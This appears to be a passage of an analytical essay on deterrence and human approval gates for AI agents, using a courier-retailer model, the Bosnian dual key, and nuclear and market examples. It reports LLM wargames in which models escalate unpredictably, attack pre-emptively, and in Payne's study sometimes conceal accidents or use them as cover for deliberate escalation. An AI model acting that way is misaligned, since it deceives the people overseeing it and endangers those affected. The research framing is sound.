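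Strengthening the responses an agent can make without approval can also push a challenger towards a more drastic provocation. Suppose the retailer does have such an option, worth 12, which nets 2 even if the courier disconnects the retailer. As long as throttling costs the retailer 3, it prefers a provocation worth just under 7, which nets almost 4. If the agent's responses without approval come to cost the retailer 6, that provocation nets less than 1, and the retailer switches to the drastic one. The courier could prevent this by making its heaviest response cost the retailer 13 instead of 10.

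Schram (2020), in *When Deterrence Fails*, reached a related result in a model of a rising state and a rival that can slow its growth with low-level attacks. When the rival is better at such attacks, the rising state may react in ways that make matters worse. Gannon and colleagues similarly warned that Russia might escalate in Ukraine, because NATO's help had made Russia's low-level operations there less promising while Russia kept its advantage in conventional forces. Russia invaded in February 2022, but it had other motives, so one invasion can't confirm the theory. It does suggest checking what else an opponent could do before making its mildest option unprofitable, though a retailer usually has fewer drastic options than a state.

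The courier could respond to repeated provocations by applying the manager's standard to a running total. Suppose the agent adds up what the retailer has taken and reduces the total by a fifth each week, and the manager approves disconnection once it reaches 7. A retailer that took 6 every weekend, which previously netted it 3 each time, would now reach a total of 6 × 0.8 + 6 = 10.8 on the second weekend. To stay below 7, it would have to wait about nine weeks between provocations, which would cut its average gain to a third of a point a week.

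The weekly reduction protects honest customers. Without it, a customer that exceeds its limit by 0.2 every week would reach a total of 7 after 35 weeks, but with the reduction the total never rises above 1. But a running total does not help against a single provocation worth 6.9.

The courier also has to choose the right harm to total. A cautious courier might instead cap the total harm its own agent can do without approval at, say, 3 a month. The agent would use up that allowance on the first weekend, so a retailer that took 6 on each of the month's five weekends would net 27 instead of 15.

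Finally, the courier could include earlier surges in the requests it sends the manager. She may be reluctant to cut off a customer over one bad night, but she may approve at a lower level if the request lists five surges in a row. The history also helps her judge whether the retailer is acting deliberately. Suppose she initially thinks there is a 20% chance that it is, and that a retailer acting deliberately would cause a surge on 80% of Saturdays and an innocent one, through random faults, on 10%. After one surge she should put the chance of deliberate overuse at 67%, and after three in a row at over 99%.

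That calculation assumes that the faults are independent, but a badly written program that runs every Saturday would produce the same pattern. The manager therefore needs somebody to check the logs or phone the retailer before she approves anything, and the queries keep arriving while she waits.

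## The waiting time: what an opponent can finish before approval comes

The operations manager may be willing to act against the retailer but still answer too late. On a Saturday night the agent's request can wait fourteen hours, and by then the retailer may have got all its holiday orders through. So the retailer has to estimate both whether the manager will approve and whether it can finish before the approval comes.

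### The race between approval and the opponent

Suppose the agent asks for permission to suspend the retailer's access until Monday. If the suspension comes in time, the orders fail, the retailer has to compensate its own customers, and it ends up losing 6. If it comes after the last order has gone through, it does the retailer no harm, and the retailer keeps its gain of 4. Let *a* again be the chance that the manager approves, and let *s* be the chance that an approved response arrives in time. The credibility of the threat is then

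p = a × s.

With a = 0.6, the retailer would hold back if every approval came in time, because deterrence requires a p of only 0.4. But if half of them come too late, p is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, and deterrence fails even though the manager is willing. To restore it, the courier would need an s of at least 0.4 / 0.6, or about 0.67.

Three delays determine s. The agent has to notice the surge, the manager has to answer, and the agent has to carry out the response. Only the second is the waiting time. Suppose the retailer needs eight hours, the agent notices after one, and a suspension takes effect at once. The manager then has seven hours. If she is equally likely to answer in each hour that the request is still open, and takes m hours on average, the chance that she answers in time is

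s = 1 − e^(−7/m).

An average wait of ten hours gives s = 0.50. The courier would have to cut the average to about 6.4 hours to reach 0.67.

The agent could also halve the retailer's speed after the first hour, which it can do without approval. The remaining seven hours of work would then take fourteen. The chance of a timely answer rises to 0.75 and p to 0.45, so the retailer holds back. Throttling can therefore strengthen a gated threat by leaving more time for approval, even if it doesn't reduce the value of the orders.

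The average wait can mislead the courier, because the retailer chooses when to start. The courier's managers might answer nine requests in ten within an hour, but a retailer that knows the staff rota will start its surge when a slower answer is likely.

A human approver is less likely to respond in time when the opponent uses AI agents. An opponent's agent might copy a customer database in forty seconds, while a manager needs several minutes to find and read the approval request. For actions that fast, s is close to zero however willing she is to approve. A second AI agent acting as approver, like the one OpenAI offers in Codex, might answer in time, but the principal then has to trust its judgement.

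### Why delay hurts denial more than punishment

The weekend suspension is a form of denial, which works only while there is still something to stop, whereas punishment can usually come later. If the courier ends the retailer's contract on Tuesday, the retailer can still lose 10 over the following months without the service, which turns its gain of 4 into a net loss of 6. The manager's delay therefore doesn't reduce the credibility of this threat, which is 0.6. With the same manager and the same waiting time, a punishment that needs approval deters the retailer, but a suspension that needs approval does not.

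A late punishment doesn't have to be so severe if the suspension sometimes arrives in time. Suppose the manager's approval always leads to one of two responses: a suspension if there is time, or a bill of K if there isn't. With a = 0.6 and s = 0.5, the retailer's expected payoff from provoking is

0.3 × (−6) + 0.3 × (4 − K) + 0.4 × 4 = 1 − 0.3K.

A bill of 3.4 is enough to make that negative, although it is less than the retailer gained.

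A long delay can make punishment less likely or less effective, though. The manager may lose interest once service is back to normal and the retailer has apologised. If her willingness to approve starts at 0.6 and falls by a tenth of its current value each day, it drops below 0.4 on the fourth day. A customer that was already planning to leave after the holiday has little to fear from losing its contract. A challenger might also destroy the means of punishing it, as an intruder would by deleting the agent's credentials. The Soviet Union built Dead Hand with that danger in mind. But a few days' delay may also allow time to gather better evidence of who was responsible, which could make an approver more willing to approve.

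The tiers in most guidance for agents don't reflect how long a response stays useful, so a response that loses its value within an hour can share a tier with one that would work equally well next month. A principal worried about deterrence has good reason to exempt the first from approval if it is reversible, and to keep requiring approval for the second.

### Faits accomplis

A *fait accompli* is a gain completed before the other side can respond. The challenger takes something without first demanding it, and leaves the defender to decide whether getting it back is worth a bigger fight.

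States have gained territory by fait accompli much more often than by threats, according to the political scientist Daniel Altman's *By Fait Accompli, Not Coercion* (2017), which uses data on all land grabs since 1918. He counted 112 seizures by fait accompli up to 2016, according to The National Interest's *Wanna Conquer Some Territory?* (2018). His book *Taking Territory* extends the data to 175 attempts at conquest between 1918 and 2024, according to the bookseller Sanctum Books. Large conquests have become rarer since 1945, but small seizures have continued, according to Dickey Center's *Dan Altman* (2026). Challengers now more often take a small region and then try to avoid a war.

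These counts fit the timing model, but they don't show that slow approval explains the pattern. A government may lose a strip of border because it has no troops there, or because it doesn't think the strip is worth a war. The counts also can't include seizures that a fast response deterred.

An opponent who finishes before approval comes also changes what the defender has to ask for, which can make approval less likely. For example, a firm's agent can stop a fraudulent payment by withholding it, but recovering the money afterwards may require a lawsuit. An approver who would agree to withhold payment 60% of the time might agree to sue only 20% of the time.

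Slides on Altman's research from the American research firm NSI (2018) recommend deterring and reversing faits accomplis instead of trying to defend against them. They describe tripwires as often the best tool. A tripwire is a small force, like the Allied garrison in West Berlin, that couldn't stop an attack but would make a wider war hard to avoid. It makes it harder for the defender's leaders to refuse, so it raises *a* but does not change *s*. It is therefore useful when leaders are reluctant or when punishment can wait. The slides warn that placing a tripwire can itself be a provocation, and that allied troops alone may not be enough to deter an attack.

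### The dual key in Bosnia

The United Nations and NATO set up a gate with two approvers during the Bosnian war of 1992 to 1995. In 1993 the UN Security Council declared Srebrenica and five other places, including the capital, Sarajevo, "safe areas" for civilians, most of them Bosnian Muslims besieged by Bosnian Serb forces. UNPROFOR, the UN peacekeeping force, had a mandate to deter attacks on these areas.

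The UN force had too few troops to do this by itself. The United Nations' *The fall of Srebrenica* (1999), the secretary-general's inquiry into the UN's own failure, reports that the force commander estimated that deterrence through strength would take about 34,000 more soldiers. The Security Council approved a "light option" of 7,600, which relied on the threat of NATO aircraft to make up the difference. Some seven months later, fewer than 3,000 of those soldiers had arrived.

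In August 1993, Serb forces were about to cut the last government-held road out of Sarajevo, and NATO prepared to bomb them. Some NATO members wanted to strike at times and places of NATO's choosing. The UN secretary-general objected, because the UN was responsible for the safety of its peacekeepers. On 9 August, NATO's governing council approved a compromise that became known as the *dual key*. The secretary-general would authorize the first use of air power, and every later air strike would need the agreement of both UNPROFOR's force commander and NATO's commander for southern Europe.

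Requiring two approvers lowers both a and s. If each independently approves 80% of requests, both will approve only 64%. If the second considers a request only after the first has approved it, their waiting times add up. But in Bosnia, NATO was usually more willing than the UN to approve, so the UN's decision mattered most.

The clearest case of an approval requirement itself preventing a response is UNPROFOR's first request for air support, on 12 March 1994. A Serb tank was shelling Bihać, another safe area, and some rounds landed near French peacekeepers. Their battalion commander sent the request to UNPROFOR headquarters, but no aircraft attacked. The United Nations blames delays in the approval process, which nobody had used before.

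The process could work much faster. Serb forces attacked the safe area of Goražde at the end of March. UNPROFOR's commander in Bosnia opposed using force and spent ten days on ceasefire talks. UNPROFOR later concluded that the Serbs had used the talks as cover for their offensive. On 10 April he warned the Serbs, and that afternoon he asked for air support. American planes dropped three bombs at 18:26. The shelling stopped, resumed the next day, and stopped again after a second attack. On 14 April the Serbs took about 150 UN personnel hostage, and the next day they broke through critical Bosnian defence lines around the town.

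The request at Goražde took hours, under the same arrangement under which the request at Bihać had failed a month earlier. Most of the delay at Goražde came before the request, while the commander looked for an alternative to force.

### Srebrenica, July 1995

On 6 July 1995, Serb forces attacked a UN observation post near Srebrenica, a town that a Dutch battalion was supposed to protect, and the UN recorded the first request for air support. On 8 July, UN officers discouraged another request, and the Serbs overran the post. The next day, the UN warned the Serbs to stop. They ignored the warning on 10 July, and the UN deferred air support again. On 11 July, after what the United Nations calls "initial confusion over air support", the town fell. NATO planes attacked that afternoon but stopped after the Serbs threatened to kill Dutch soldiers they had captured. Over the following days, Bosnian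 Serb forces murdered more than 7,000 Muslim men and boys.

Leading decision-makers from the war met in The Hague in 2015 to examine what had gone wrong. They agreed that the "cumbersome" dual key had hampered an effective response, according to the US Holocaust Memorial Museum's *International Decision-Making in the Age of Genocide* (2015). But five days passed between the first request and the fall of the town, which is a long time even when two approvers are needed. Confusion wasted valuable hours on the last morning, whereas the requests on earlier days failed because UN officers didn't want to approve them.

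In the model, *s* was fairly high for most of that week and *a* was low. The difference matters because a faster process would have done little about the reluctance, and several things besides the gate could explain that reluctance.

Bucknam (2003), in *Responsibility of Command*, a study of how UN and NATO commanders influenced the air operations over Bosnia, writes that Serb threats against peacekeepers held NATO's air power in check. The governments that had sent peacekeepers strongly opposed bombing because the Serbs could easily retaliate against the peacekeepers, and each one within the Serbs' reach made approval riskier. NATO's attacks near Pale, the Bosnian Serb headquarters, in May 1995 had led to another hostage crisis.

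Removing the UN's key would not have solved this problem. Britain and France, which had the largest contingents of peacekeepers, were leading members of NATO and would probably have opposed many of the same strikes in its council. The reluctance to strike was also part of the reason the UN had a key, since the secretary-general had insisted on a say in order to protect the peacekeepers.

The mandate also caused hesitation. At Goražde, UNPROFOR's commander held that a Serb attack on government troops defending the edge of a safe area didn't count as an attack on the safe area. An approver who reads a mandate this way can withhold approval until the attackers are almost in the town. David Harland, a UN official in Sarajevo who wrote the 1999 report, told the conference in The Hague that the Serbs paid close attention to how threatening NATO seemed. He said that whenever the mandate looked too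 unclear to permit a serious threat, "they would probe further". RFE/RL reported that Harland also blamed the UN's command structure and thought the failure to use air power had contributed "very largely" to the fall of Srebrenica.

The United States, France and Britain may also have decided not to bomb at all. Wim Kok, the Dutch prime minister at the time, said in The Hague that nobody had told him the three countries had agreed on an unpublicized bombing pause in June 1995. If the pause was still in force in July, approval would have been very unlikely, no matter who had the authority to give it. Records of the leaders' phone calls were still classified in 2015, so the pause's terms and duration remained uncertain. A secret pause could explain why help didn't come, but it could explain the Serbs' decision to attack only if they knew or guessed that it existed.

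Milan Gvero, an aide to the Serb commander Ratko Mladić, told the Bosnian Serb assembly on 6 August 1995 that the Serbs had entered Srebrenica because they judged that the international community "would not react immediately". He connected this judgment to the weak international response when Croatia captured Serb-held Western Slavonia in May. He didn't mention the dual key. Gvero was addressing a friendly assembly after a victory and may not have described the decision honestly, but his speech suggests that the Serbs were relying on the outside powers' general unwillingness to act, of which the approval procedure was at most a part.

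### What changed before the August campaign

Allied governments met in London later in July and decided to use air power if the Serbs attacked Goražde, then extended that commitment to the other safe areas. The secretary-general transferred the UN's key from civilian officials to General Bernard Janvier, the force commander. British troops left Goražde in late August, so the Serbs had fewer peacekeepers to seize. When a shell killed dozens of people in Sarajevo's Markale market on 28 August, the UN and NATO quickly turned their keys, and NATO began a large bombing campaign on 30 August.

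The dual key still existed in August, which is good evidence that two approvers didn't by themselves make a response impossible. But the approvers, their instructions, the risk to peacekeepers and the political response to the massacre had all changed within a few weeks, so we can't tell from this case how much any one of them mattered. The bombing's effect is also hard to isolate, because the Serbs were losing ground to a Croatian offensive at the same time. Bucknam says the campaign played an important part in the negotiated end to the war, but reports that most professional officers thought air power was one of several necessary elements.

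If a firm finds that its approvers rarely let its AI agent retaliate, it should check whether the requests expire unread or whether people read them and hesitate, because a faster messaging system fixes only the first problem.

### Approving a response in advance

Pre-authorization removes the waiting time because the approver decides before the provocation. The courier's manager could approve in advance a weekend suspension for any customer that sends three times its limit for an hour. The agent would still need time to notice the surge and act, but it wouldn't have to wait for someone to answer the phone on Saturday night.

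NATO tried something similar in February 1994, after a mortar round killed 68 people in the same Sarajevo marketplace. It gave both sides ten days to withdraw their heavy weapons at least 20 km from the city centre or put them under UN control. Any weapons left after that would be subject to air strikes. Both sides mostly complied, and the shooting around Sarajevo fell substantially. UNPROFOR's commander had also negotiated a ceasefire, which he thought the Serbs accepted partly because of the threatened strikes. However, strikes still needed the UN's agreement, and some UN officials had serious reservations as the deadline approached, so the approval was less complete than the ultimatum implied.

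Such a rule works only for events that fit its definition. A weapon 21 km from Sarajevo fell outside NATO's definition, and a retailer that sends 2.9 times its limit would fall outside the courier's. An opponent's uncertainty about the definition helps the defender. If the retailer assigns probability d to its surge triggering the pre-authorized suspension, and otherwise expects the old p of 0.3, the threat's credibility is d + 0.3(1 − d), which reaches 0.4 once d is one in seven.

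The principal also gives up the chance to reconsider. The surge might come from a hospital that has just taken in the victims of a train crash, a case nobody considered when writing the rule. The manager could list exceptions, but a dishonest customer could imitate any of them.

### What happens when nobody answers

A principal can instead keep the approval request and change what happens when it goes unanswered. With a = 0.6 and a 0.5 chance of an answer in time, the credibility of the suspension is 0.3 under the usual default of refusing or waiting. If silence counts as approval, credibility rises to 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.8, because the retailer avoids suspension only if the manager refuses in time.

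Approving suspensions by default harms innocent customers. Suppose the manager answers half the time and always recognises a software fault when she does. Approval by default then suspends half of the customers whose software has failed. The courier could compromise by having the agent decide at random whether to suspend a customer when time runs out.

| If nobody answers in time | Credibility against deliberate overuse | Chance of suspending an innocent customer |
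|---|---|---|
| The agent does nothing | 0.3 | 0% |
| The agent suspends with a one-in-five chance | 0.4 | 10% |
| The agent always suspends | 0.8 | 50% |

The one-in-five draw is just enough to deter the retailer in this example and harms far fewer innocent customers than automatic suspension, but it would be hard to explain to the customers it does harm.

The courier also has to set the deadline. A two-hour limit stops the retailer early, but a manager who takes ten hours on average would answer only 18% of requests in that time, and the agent would decide the rest. Third parties could also exploit a default of approval. A competitor could steal the retailer's credentials, cause a surge on Saturday night, and let the courier's agent knock the retailer offline for the rest of the weekend. Under a default of refusal, the same trick would fail unless it also fooled a manager.

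A mild default avoids some of these problems. The agent could throttle the customer more heavily until someone answers, which harms an innocent customer less than a suspension would and gives the manager more time.

### NATO's new authority over drones

NATO has recently tried to shorten the waiting time in another way, by delegating decisions to military officers. In September 2025, Russian drones entered Poland and Romania, and three Russian MiG-31 fighters flew into Estonian airspace, according to Babel's *NATO fighters will be able to shoot down air targets*. At the time, each NATO member set its own rules for using its weapons. Some allies complained that differences between these rules kept NATO's supreme commander in Europe from dealing quickly with air threats, according to the Ukrainian news site LB.ua's *НАТО планує розширити повноваження головнокомандувача для збиття безпілотників*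 (2026), which cites Politico.

In July 2026, NATO agreed to turn its air policing mission over Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania into an air defence mission. Under air policing, fighters mostly identified and escorted intruders. Lithuania's president said pilots would have a wider mandate that includes destroying "objects that pose a threat", according to Reuters' *NATO upgrades Baltic Air Policing mission to air defence*. Daily Baltic's *NATO shifted Baltic air policing to air defence mission in August* (2026) reported that the change took effect in August.

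It is less clear who must still approve a shot. LB.ua's *НАТО змінює місію повітряного патрулювання Балтії на місію протиповітряної оборони* (2026) reported that pilots no longer need further political approval from national capitals, and that NATO's air operations centre in Uedem, Germany, will make the decisions. In ERR News' *NATO's Baltic Air Policing mission upgrades to air defense mission* (2026), Estonia's defence minister, Hanno Pevkur, said the main difference was the authority given to the supreme commander and to pilots, but declined to give details. Jaak Tarien, a former head of Estonia's air force, said in ERR News' *Former Air Force chief* that he assumed a duty officer watching a screen would now decide, instead of someone on the phone. He couldn't confirm this and expected the details to stay classified.

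The case for speed is strong when the aim is denial, such as shooting down a drone, because an aircraft travelling at over 1,000 km/h can cross Estonia in minutes. But there is little evidence yet on deterrence. NATO members met on 12 August to discuss new airspace violations in Poland and Romania (NATO, 2026), but the Baltic mission doesn't cover those countries. In mid-September, Italian jets shot down a drone over Lithuania that was probably Russian. The mission can therefore respond, but one intrusion isn't enough to tell whether Russia now sends fewer drones than it otherwise would.

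Most of the recent intruders were Ukrainian drones that Russian jamming had knocked off course, according to Європейська правда's *В Литві роз’яснили, що означає розширення місії НАТО з патрулювання неба* (2026). Deterrence doesn't work on drones that stray by accident. Shooting them down may still protect people on the ground, but they belong to a country that NATO supports.

Delegation also leaves the other delays in place. Špokas (2026), in *NATO air defence pledge for Baltics*, reported in July that NATO had not fulfilled an earlier promise of air defences for the region, so an officer with full authority to fire may lack the missiles to do it. Identification takes time too. Tarien pointed out that civilian planes still use the same airspace, and that a radar track alone can't rule out a hobby pilot in a Cessna with his son on board.

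## The pause as a brake on mistakes and spirals

Waiting for approval gives the retailer time to finish its orders, but it also gives the courier time to find out whether the surge came from a software fault or stolen credentials. An agent that disconnects at once will sometimes punish a customer that did nothing wrong. The customer's agent may then retaliate, and a customer that fears such a mistake may decide to act first. An approval step can reduce these dangers, but only if the approver can tell a mistake from an attack.

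### How mistakes change the credibility a threat needs

Let f be the probability that the courier disconnects an innocent retailer. Like the risk of an accidental launch in Schwartz and Horowitz's surveys, this raises the credibility that deterrence requires:

p ≥ (G + fL) / (G + L).

Suppose a fault that looks like deliberate overuse hits one retailer in five during the holiday season. An agent without a gate disconnects every retailer that sends three times its limit, so p = 1 and f = 0.2. With a gate, the operations manager approves 60% of requests to disconnect deliberate offenders but only 10% of those for retailers with a fault, so p = 0.6 and f = 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02. The last row of the table shows a more reluctant manager, who approves only 30% of requests against offenders.

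| Arrangement | p | f | Credibility needed | Does the retailer hold back? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | 1 | 0.2 | 0.52 | Yes, with 0.48 to spare |
| Manager approves 60% | 0.6 | 0.02 | 0.412 | Yes, with 0.188 to spare |
| Manager approves 30% | 0.3 | 0.02 | 0.412 | No, 0.112 short |

The first manager preserves deterrence and cuts wrongful disconnections from 200 to 20 per thousand innocent retailers. Each prevented disconnection saves the retailer 6 and the courier 2. However, the courier has less margin for error about how the retailer sees the threat. The reluctant manager prevents just as many mistakes, but deterrence fails. Even a manager who never punished an innocent retailer would need to approve 40% of the requests against offenders to preserve deterrence.

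A gate can also strengthen deterrence. In this example, cutting *f* from 0.2 to 0.02 makes holding back worth 1.08 more to the retailer. But if the manager refuses some justified requests, provoking also becomes worth more, by 10 × (1 − *a*). The first effect is larger when *a* is above about 0.89, so the retailer has less reason to provoke when a manager nearly always approves justified requests than when the agent acts alone.

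The gain matters most when the agent often misses cheating. Suppose it notices only half of all deliberate surges but still disconnects every retailer with a fault. Without a gate, p is 0.5, below the required 0.52, and the retailer may as well cheat, since it might lose its connection even if it behaves. A manager who approves 85% of the justified requests lowers p to 0.425, but she also lowers the requirement to 0.412, so the retailer behaves.

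If the threat deters everybody, though, nobody overuses the service on purpose and every request the manager sees is a mistake. If she notices this and starts refusing everything, *a* falls to 0 and retailers can cheat again. She has to judge each request on its own evidence, such as whether the extra queries relate to real orders, and ignore how past requests turned out.

### The Soviet false alarm of 1983

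The best-known case of a person catching a machine's mistake comes from the Cold War. On 1 September 1983, the Soviet military shot down a commercial airliner that had strayed into Soviet airspace, killing all 269 people on board, including an American congressman. The Soviet Union went on alert because it feared retaliation. Just after midnight on 26 September, its satellite warning system falsely reported that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, according to Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), a book on autonomous weapons. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty, and his job was to report a launch to his superiors, but he doubted the warning and didn't act on it.

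Petrov was not strictly an approver, since he could not authorize or refuse a nuclear strike. His superiors might also have doubted the warning. The case shows that a person can catch an error when both sides expect the worst, but not how often people do so. The same scepticism would have been disastrous if the attack had been real.

Real attacks are so rare that scepticism about an alarm is often justified. If a warning system raises one false alarm every ten years and a real attack comes once a century, ten alarms out of eleven are false. Checking is therefore very valuable, as long as the defender can still respond afterwards.

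Falcone, Rodriguez Cefalu and colleagues (2023), in *Prove It Before You Use It*, argue that American nuclear policy gives the president too little time for this. Since 1979, the United States has kept the option of launching its missiles before incoming ones land. That allows about 30 minutes, and the launch sequence takes at least five, which leaves at most about 25 for detecting the attack, assessing it, contacting the president and making the decision.

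Falcone and colleagues favour a policy proposed by James Winnefeld, a retired admiral. The president could order a delayed strike and cancel it if the warning proved false. Unless he cancelled it, American forces would carry it out even if he died or lost contact with them. Falcone and colleagues expect this to strengthen deterrence too, because an enemy might otherwise hope to escape retaliation by corrupting American warning data and leaving the president unsure what to do.

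The proposal depends on weapons surviving the first strike. Falcone and colleagues cite simulations from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which hundreds of American missiles in silos would probably survive. They concede that an attacker could fake a convincing signal on several systems at once, wait for the president to give the delayed order, and then cut communications so that he couldn't cancel it. The safety of any cancellable threat depends on the channel for cancelling it, and so does the safety of an AI agent that acts unless somebody stops it.

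### Chains of automatic retaliation

A false alarm does more damage when the other side also retaliates automatically. Suppose the courier's agent wrongly disconnects the retailer, and the retailer's agent withholds a payment in response. The courier's agent then holds back the retailer's parcels, the retailer's agent files a batch of claims, and so on. If each agent answers 95% of the hostile acts it detects, the first mistake leads to 0.95 / 0.05 = 19 further acts on average. At half a minute each, the exchange is over in under ten minutes, before anyone at either firm has read a message about it.

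Now suppose one or both agents need approval for every hostile act, and each approver agrees 60% of the time. An agent that needs approval then answers 0.95 × 0.6 = 57% of the hostile acts against it.

| Who needs approval | Further hostile acts after the first mistake, on average |
|---|---|
| Neither agent | 19 |
| Only the courier's agent | 3.3 |
| Only the retailer's agent | 2.4 |
| Both agents | 1.3 |

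One gate achieves most of the reduction, because a chain continues only if both sides keep responding. The retailer's gate has a slightly larger effect here because its agent replies first. The courier's gate would also have prevented many of the initial mistakes.

These figures assume that approvers stay calm. If the courier's manager sees only that the retailer has withheld a payment, she may take it for an unprovoked attack and approve retaliation 90% of the time. If hers is the only gate, the average then rises from 3.3 to about 9. The agent's request should therefore include what the agent itself did first.

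Something similar happened in a wargame that RAND, an American research organisation, described in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020). Both sides had AI and autonomous systems, whose speed led to unintended escalation. RAND also expects machines to be worse than people at understanding the signals that deterrence relies on, particularly signals that the other side wants to de-escalate. Automated escalation could therefore continue after one side had tried to stop it.

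RAND calls the study exploratory, and we can't tell from a single game how often this would happen or whether an approval step would have prevented it. The players also changed how much autonomy their systems had in order to signal resolve, which complicates the case for gates. A commander who removes an approval step merely to shoot down drones faster might appear to be preparing an attack. Restoring the step could signal restraint, if the other side can see the change.

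### The fear of being struck first

Two parties that would both prefer peace may still fight if each thinks the other is about to strike. Schelling called this the reciprocal fear of surprise attack. Firms can face it too. Suppose the retailer can move all its business to another courier without notice, at a cost of 2. Being disconnected during the holiday rush would cost it 6. It does better to leave first if it thinks the chance of disconnection is above 2/6, or one in three.

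With f = 0.2 and no other worries, it stays. But after a bitter argument over the contract, it might also see a 20% chance that the courier will deliberately disconnect it before it can leave. The total risk is then 1 − 0.8 × 0.8 = 36%, and it leaves. If a gate cuts f to 0.02, the total risk falls to 1 − 0.98 × 0.8, or about 22%, and it stays. The courier then has less reason to fear a sudden departure.

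Language models give this kind of reason for attacking when they play against each other. In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, Chupilkin (2026) ran 320 games with four models. In each round, the players chose between attacking and doing nothing, without seeing each other's choice. Any attack ended the game. An agent did best by attacking alone, second best if neither attacked, third best if both attacked, and worst if it was attacked while doing nothing.

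| Version of the game | Share of games that ended in an attack |
|---|---|
| Two agents that don't know how long the game will last | 65% |
| The same, with three agents | 81.3% |
| Two agents that know there are ten rounds | 100% |
| Two agents that can send public messages | 42.5% |

In the basic game, the agents sometimes described an attack as a precaution in their private reasoning. However, attacking was also the better choice in any single round, whatever the other agent did, so an agent with no fear might also have attacked.

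Agents could read each other's messages only from the second round onwards, but nearly all the attacks, with or without messages, came in the first round. So most of the drop from 65% to 42.5% must have come before either agent had read a message. Perhaps the models attacked less because they expected to be able to talk later. If so, two principals who are known to talk before their agents do anything drastic might reduce the incentive to strike first, even during periods when they don't talk.

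### Simulated crises between language models

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes an early experiment in which language models led fictional nations. It tested GPT-4, Claude 2 and three other models of that generation. In each simulation, eight agents running the same model each led one nation for fourteen turns without human oversight, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from diplomatic visits to a nuclear attack. All five models escalated in ways that were hard to predict. They tended to start arms races and, in rare cases, used nuclear weapons.

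A human approver would restrain a language model only if people are calmer than the model. *Human vs. Machine* (2024) compared 107 national security experts with language models in a fictional US-China crisis. The models were significantly more aggressive than the experts, according to *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026). This supports the case for a human check, at least for the models of that time.

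Payne's own simulation used GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, which newer models have since overtaken. In 21 games, the models played the leaders of two nuclear powers. Each turn, both sides simultaneously chose an action from a ladder running from surrender to all-out nuclear war. A nuclear-level action had a 5–15% chance of accidentally becoming one to three rungs more severe than the model had chosen, and only the side responsible knew that it was an accident. At least one such accident happened in 86% of the games.

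Accidents caused two of the three all-out nuclear wars. In both cases, GPT-5.2 had chosen a lower level of escalation, and the accident raised it to the highest. An approver who reviewed only the model's choice would have missed the accident, which happened afterwards. To catch such an error, somebody has to check the action that is about to take effect. But GPT-5.2's choices, a final nuclear warning and an expanded nuclear campaign, were already extreme, and a human approver might well have refused both.

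An approver on the receiving side would have a harder task. She could ask whether the attack was intended, but Payne's models did not always favor disclosing their accidents. Some reasoned that an accident made them look usefully reckless, or gave cover for a deliberate escalation. The courier's manager would face the same problem if the retailer blamed every surge on a fault, or denied a real fault to look dangerous.

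The simulation also suggests that automated crises may not end on their own. Opponents de-escalated after only 25% of the 268 nuclear-level actions. The ladder included eight concessions, from a minimal one to complete surrender, and no model chose any of them. People make concessions fairly often, so referring the decision to a person might at least bring those options back into consideration.

Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, came closest to testing a pause. They reran a version of Rivera and colleagues' wargame with Mistral-7B, a small model, and added a short instruction to think before acting. Over ten runs per condition, asking the model to weigh its objectives against the risk of an unwanted reaction lowered the average escalation score from 6.37 to 4.61. Asking it to think specifically about de-escalation lowered the score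 to 2.76 and eliminated nuclear attacks.

However, the same model did the reflecting, and no second party could refuse its decisions. All eight nations also received the instruction, so the result doesn't show how one cautious nation would fare among seven aggressive ones. Elbaum and Panter acknowledge that their game does not measure whether the nations achieved their aims. A nation could therefore have scored well by letting its neighbours take whatever they wanted.

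None of these simulations requires an agent to get approval before acting, and searches have found no experiment that varies an approval step between interacting AI agents. A researcher could adapt Payne's game by requiring neither side, one side or both to get a person's approval for actions above a certain rung. The game should keep its accidents, and the researcher would need to count deliberate provocations as well as wars. Otherwise, an approval requirement that prevented every accident but invited constant exploitation would look like a success.

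### What stock-market halts suggest

Stock exchanges have used publicly known pauses for decades. After the crash of October 1987, American exchanges introduced *circuit breakers*, rules that stop all trading when prices fall by a set amount. Under the current rules, a fall of 7% or 13% in the S&P 500 index normally halts trading for fifteen minutes, and a fall of 20% closes the market for the day. The pause gives traders time to check whether bad news is real and to find buyers.

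Because everyone knows the limits, a trader who expects a halt has a reason to sell before it begins. If enough traders do this, the rule speeds up the fall. Economists call this the *magnet effect*, and the evidence for it is disputed.

China's experience in 2016 seems a clear example. Its new rule halted trading for fifteen minutes after a 5% fall and for the rest of the day after a 7% fall. Prices hit both limits on 4 January, the first trading day of the year, and again on 7 January, when they reached the second within about two minutes of trading resuming. Regulators suspended the rule that night. But American prices hit the 7% limit on four days in March 2020 and did not reach the next limit, 13%, on any of them.

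The spacing between the halts may explain the difference. After the first halt, Chinese traders were only two percentage points from being locked in until the next day, while American traders were thirteen points away. Neither case is a clean test, because Chinese shares were falling for other reasons, and prices near a limit are usually falling fast already, with or without a rule.

Circuit breakers stop everybody, whereas an authorization gate on the courier's agent stops only the courier, and the retailer can use the pause to complete a fait accompli. A closer equivalent to a circuit breaker would be a contract that froze both agents for ten minutes after, say, three hostile acts. The Chinese case suggests that the firms shouldn't add a weekend-long freeze after a fourth act. An agent that expected the long freeze would have a reason to make its last move immediately and as effective as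 possible.

Payne's games also suggest that a known endpoint may encourage escalation. GPT-5.2's median peak escalation was 175 in scenarios without a deadline and 900 in scenarios with one, on a scale that ends at 1,000. The scenarios differed in other ways too, but a pause that one side sees as its last chance to act could plausibly have the same effect.

### Approvers who approve everything

The main objection to relying on a gate is that the approver may stop checking. Rivera and colleagues warn that decision-makers could come to rely on an agent's advice and carry out its proposals with little thought, which would leave the agent in charge. James Johnson, a researcher on nuclear policy, argued in 2020 that decision-support tools would destabilise a crisis if they replaced human judgement, empathy and intuition.

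Two problems can lead to this. *Automation bias* is the tendency to trust a machine's output over other evidence. *Approval fatigue* is the loss of attention that comes from answering too many requests. A manager who has approved forty refunds in a morning may approve a disconnection with little attention, even if she doesn't especially trust the agent.

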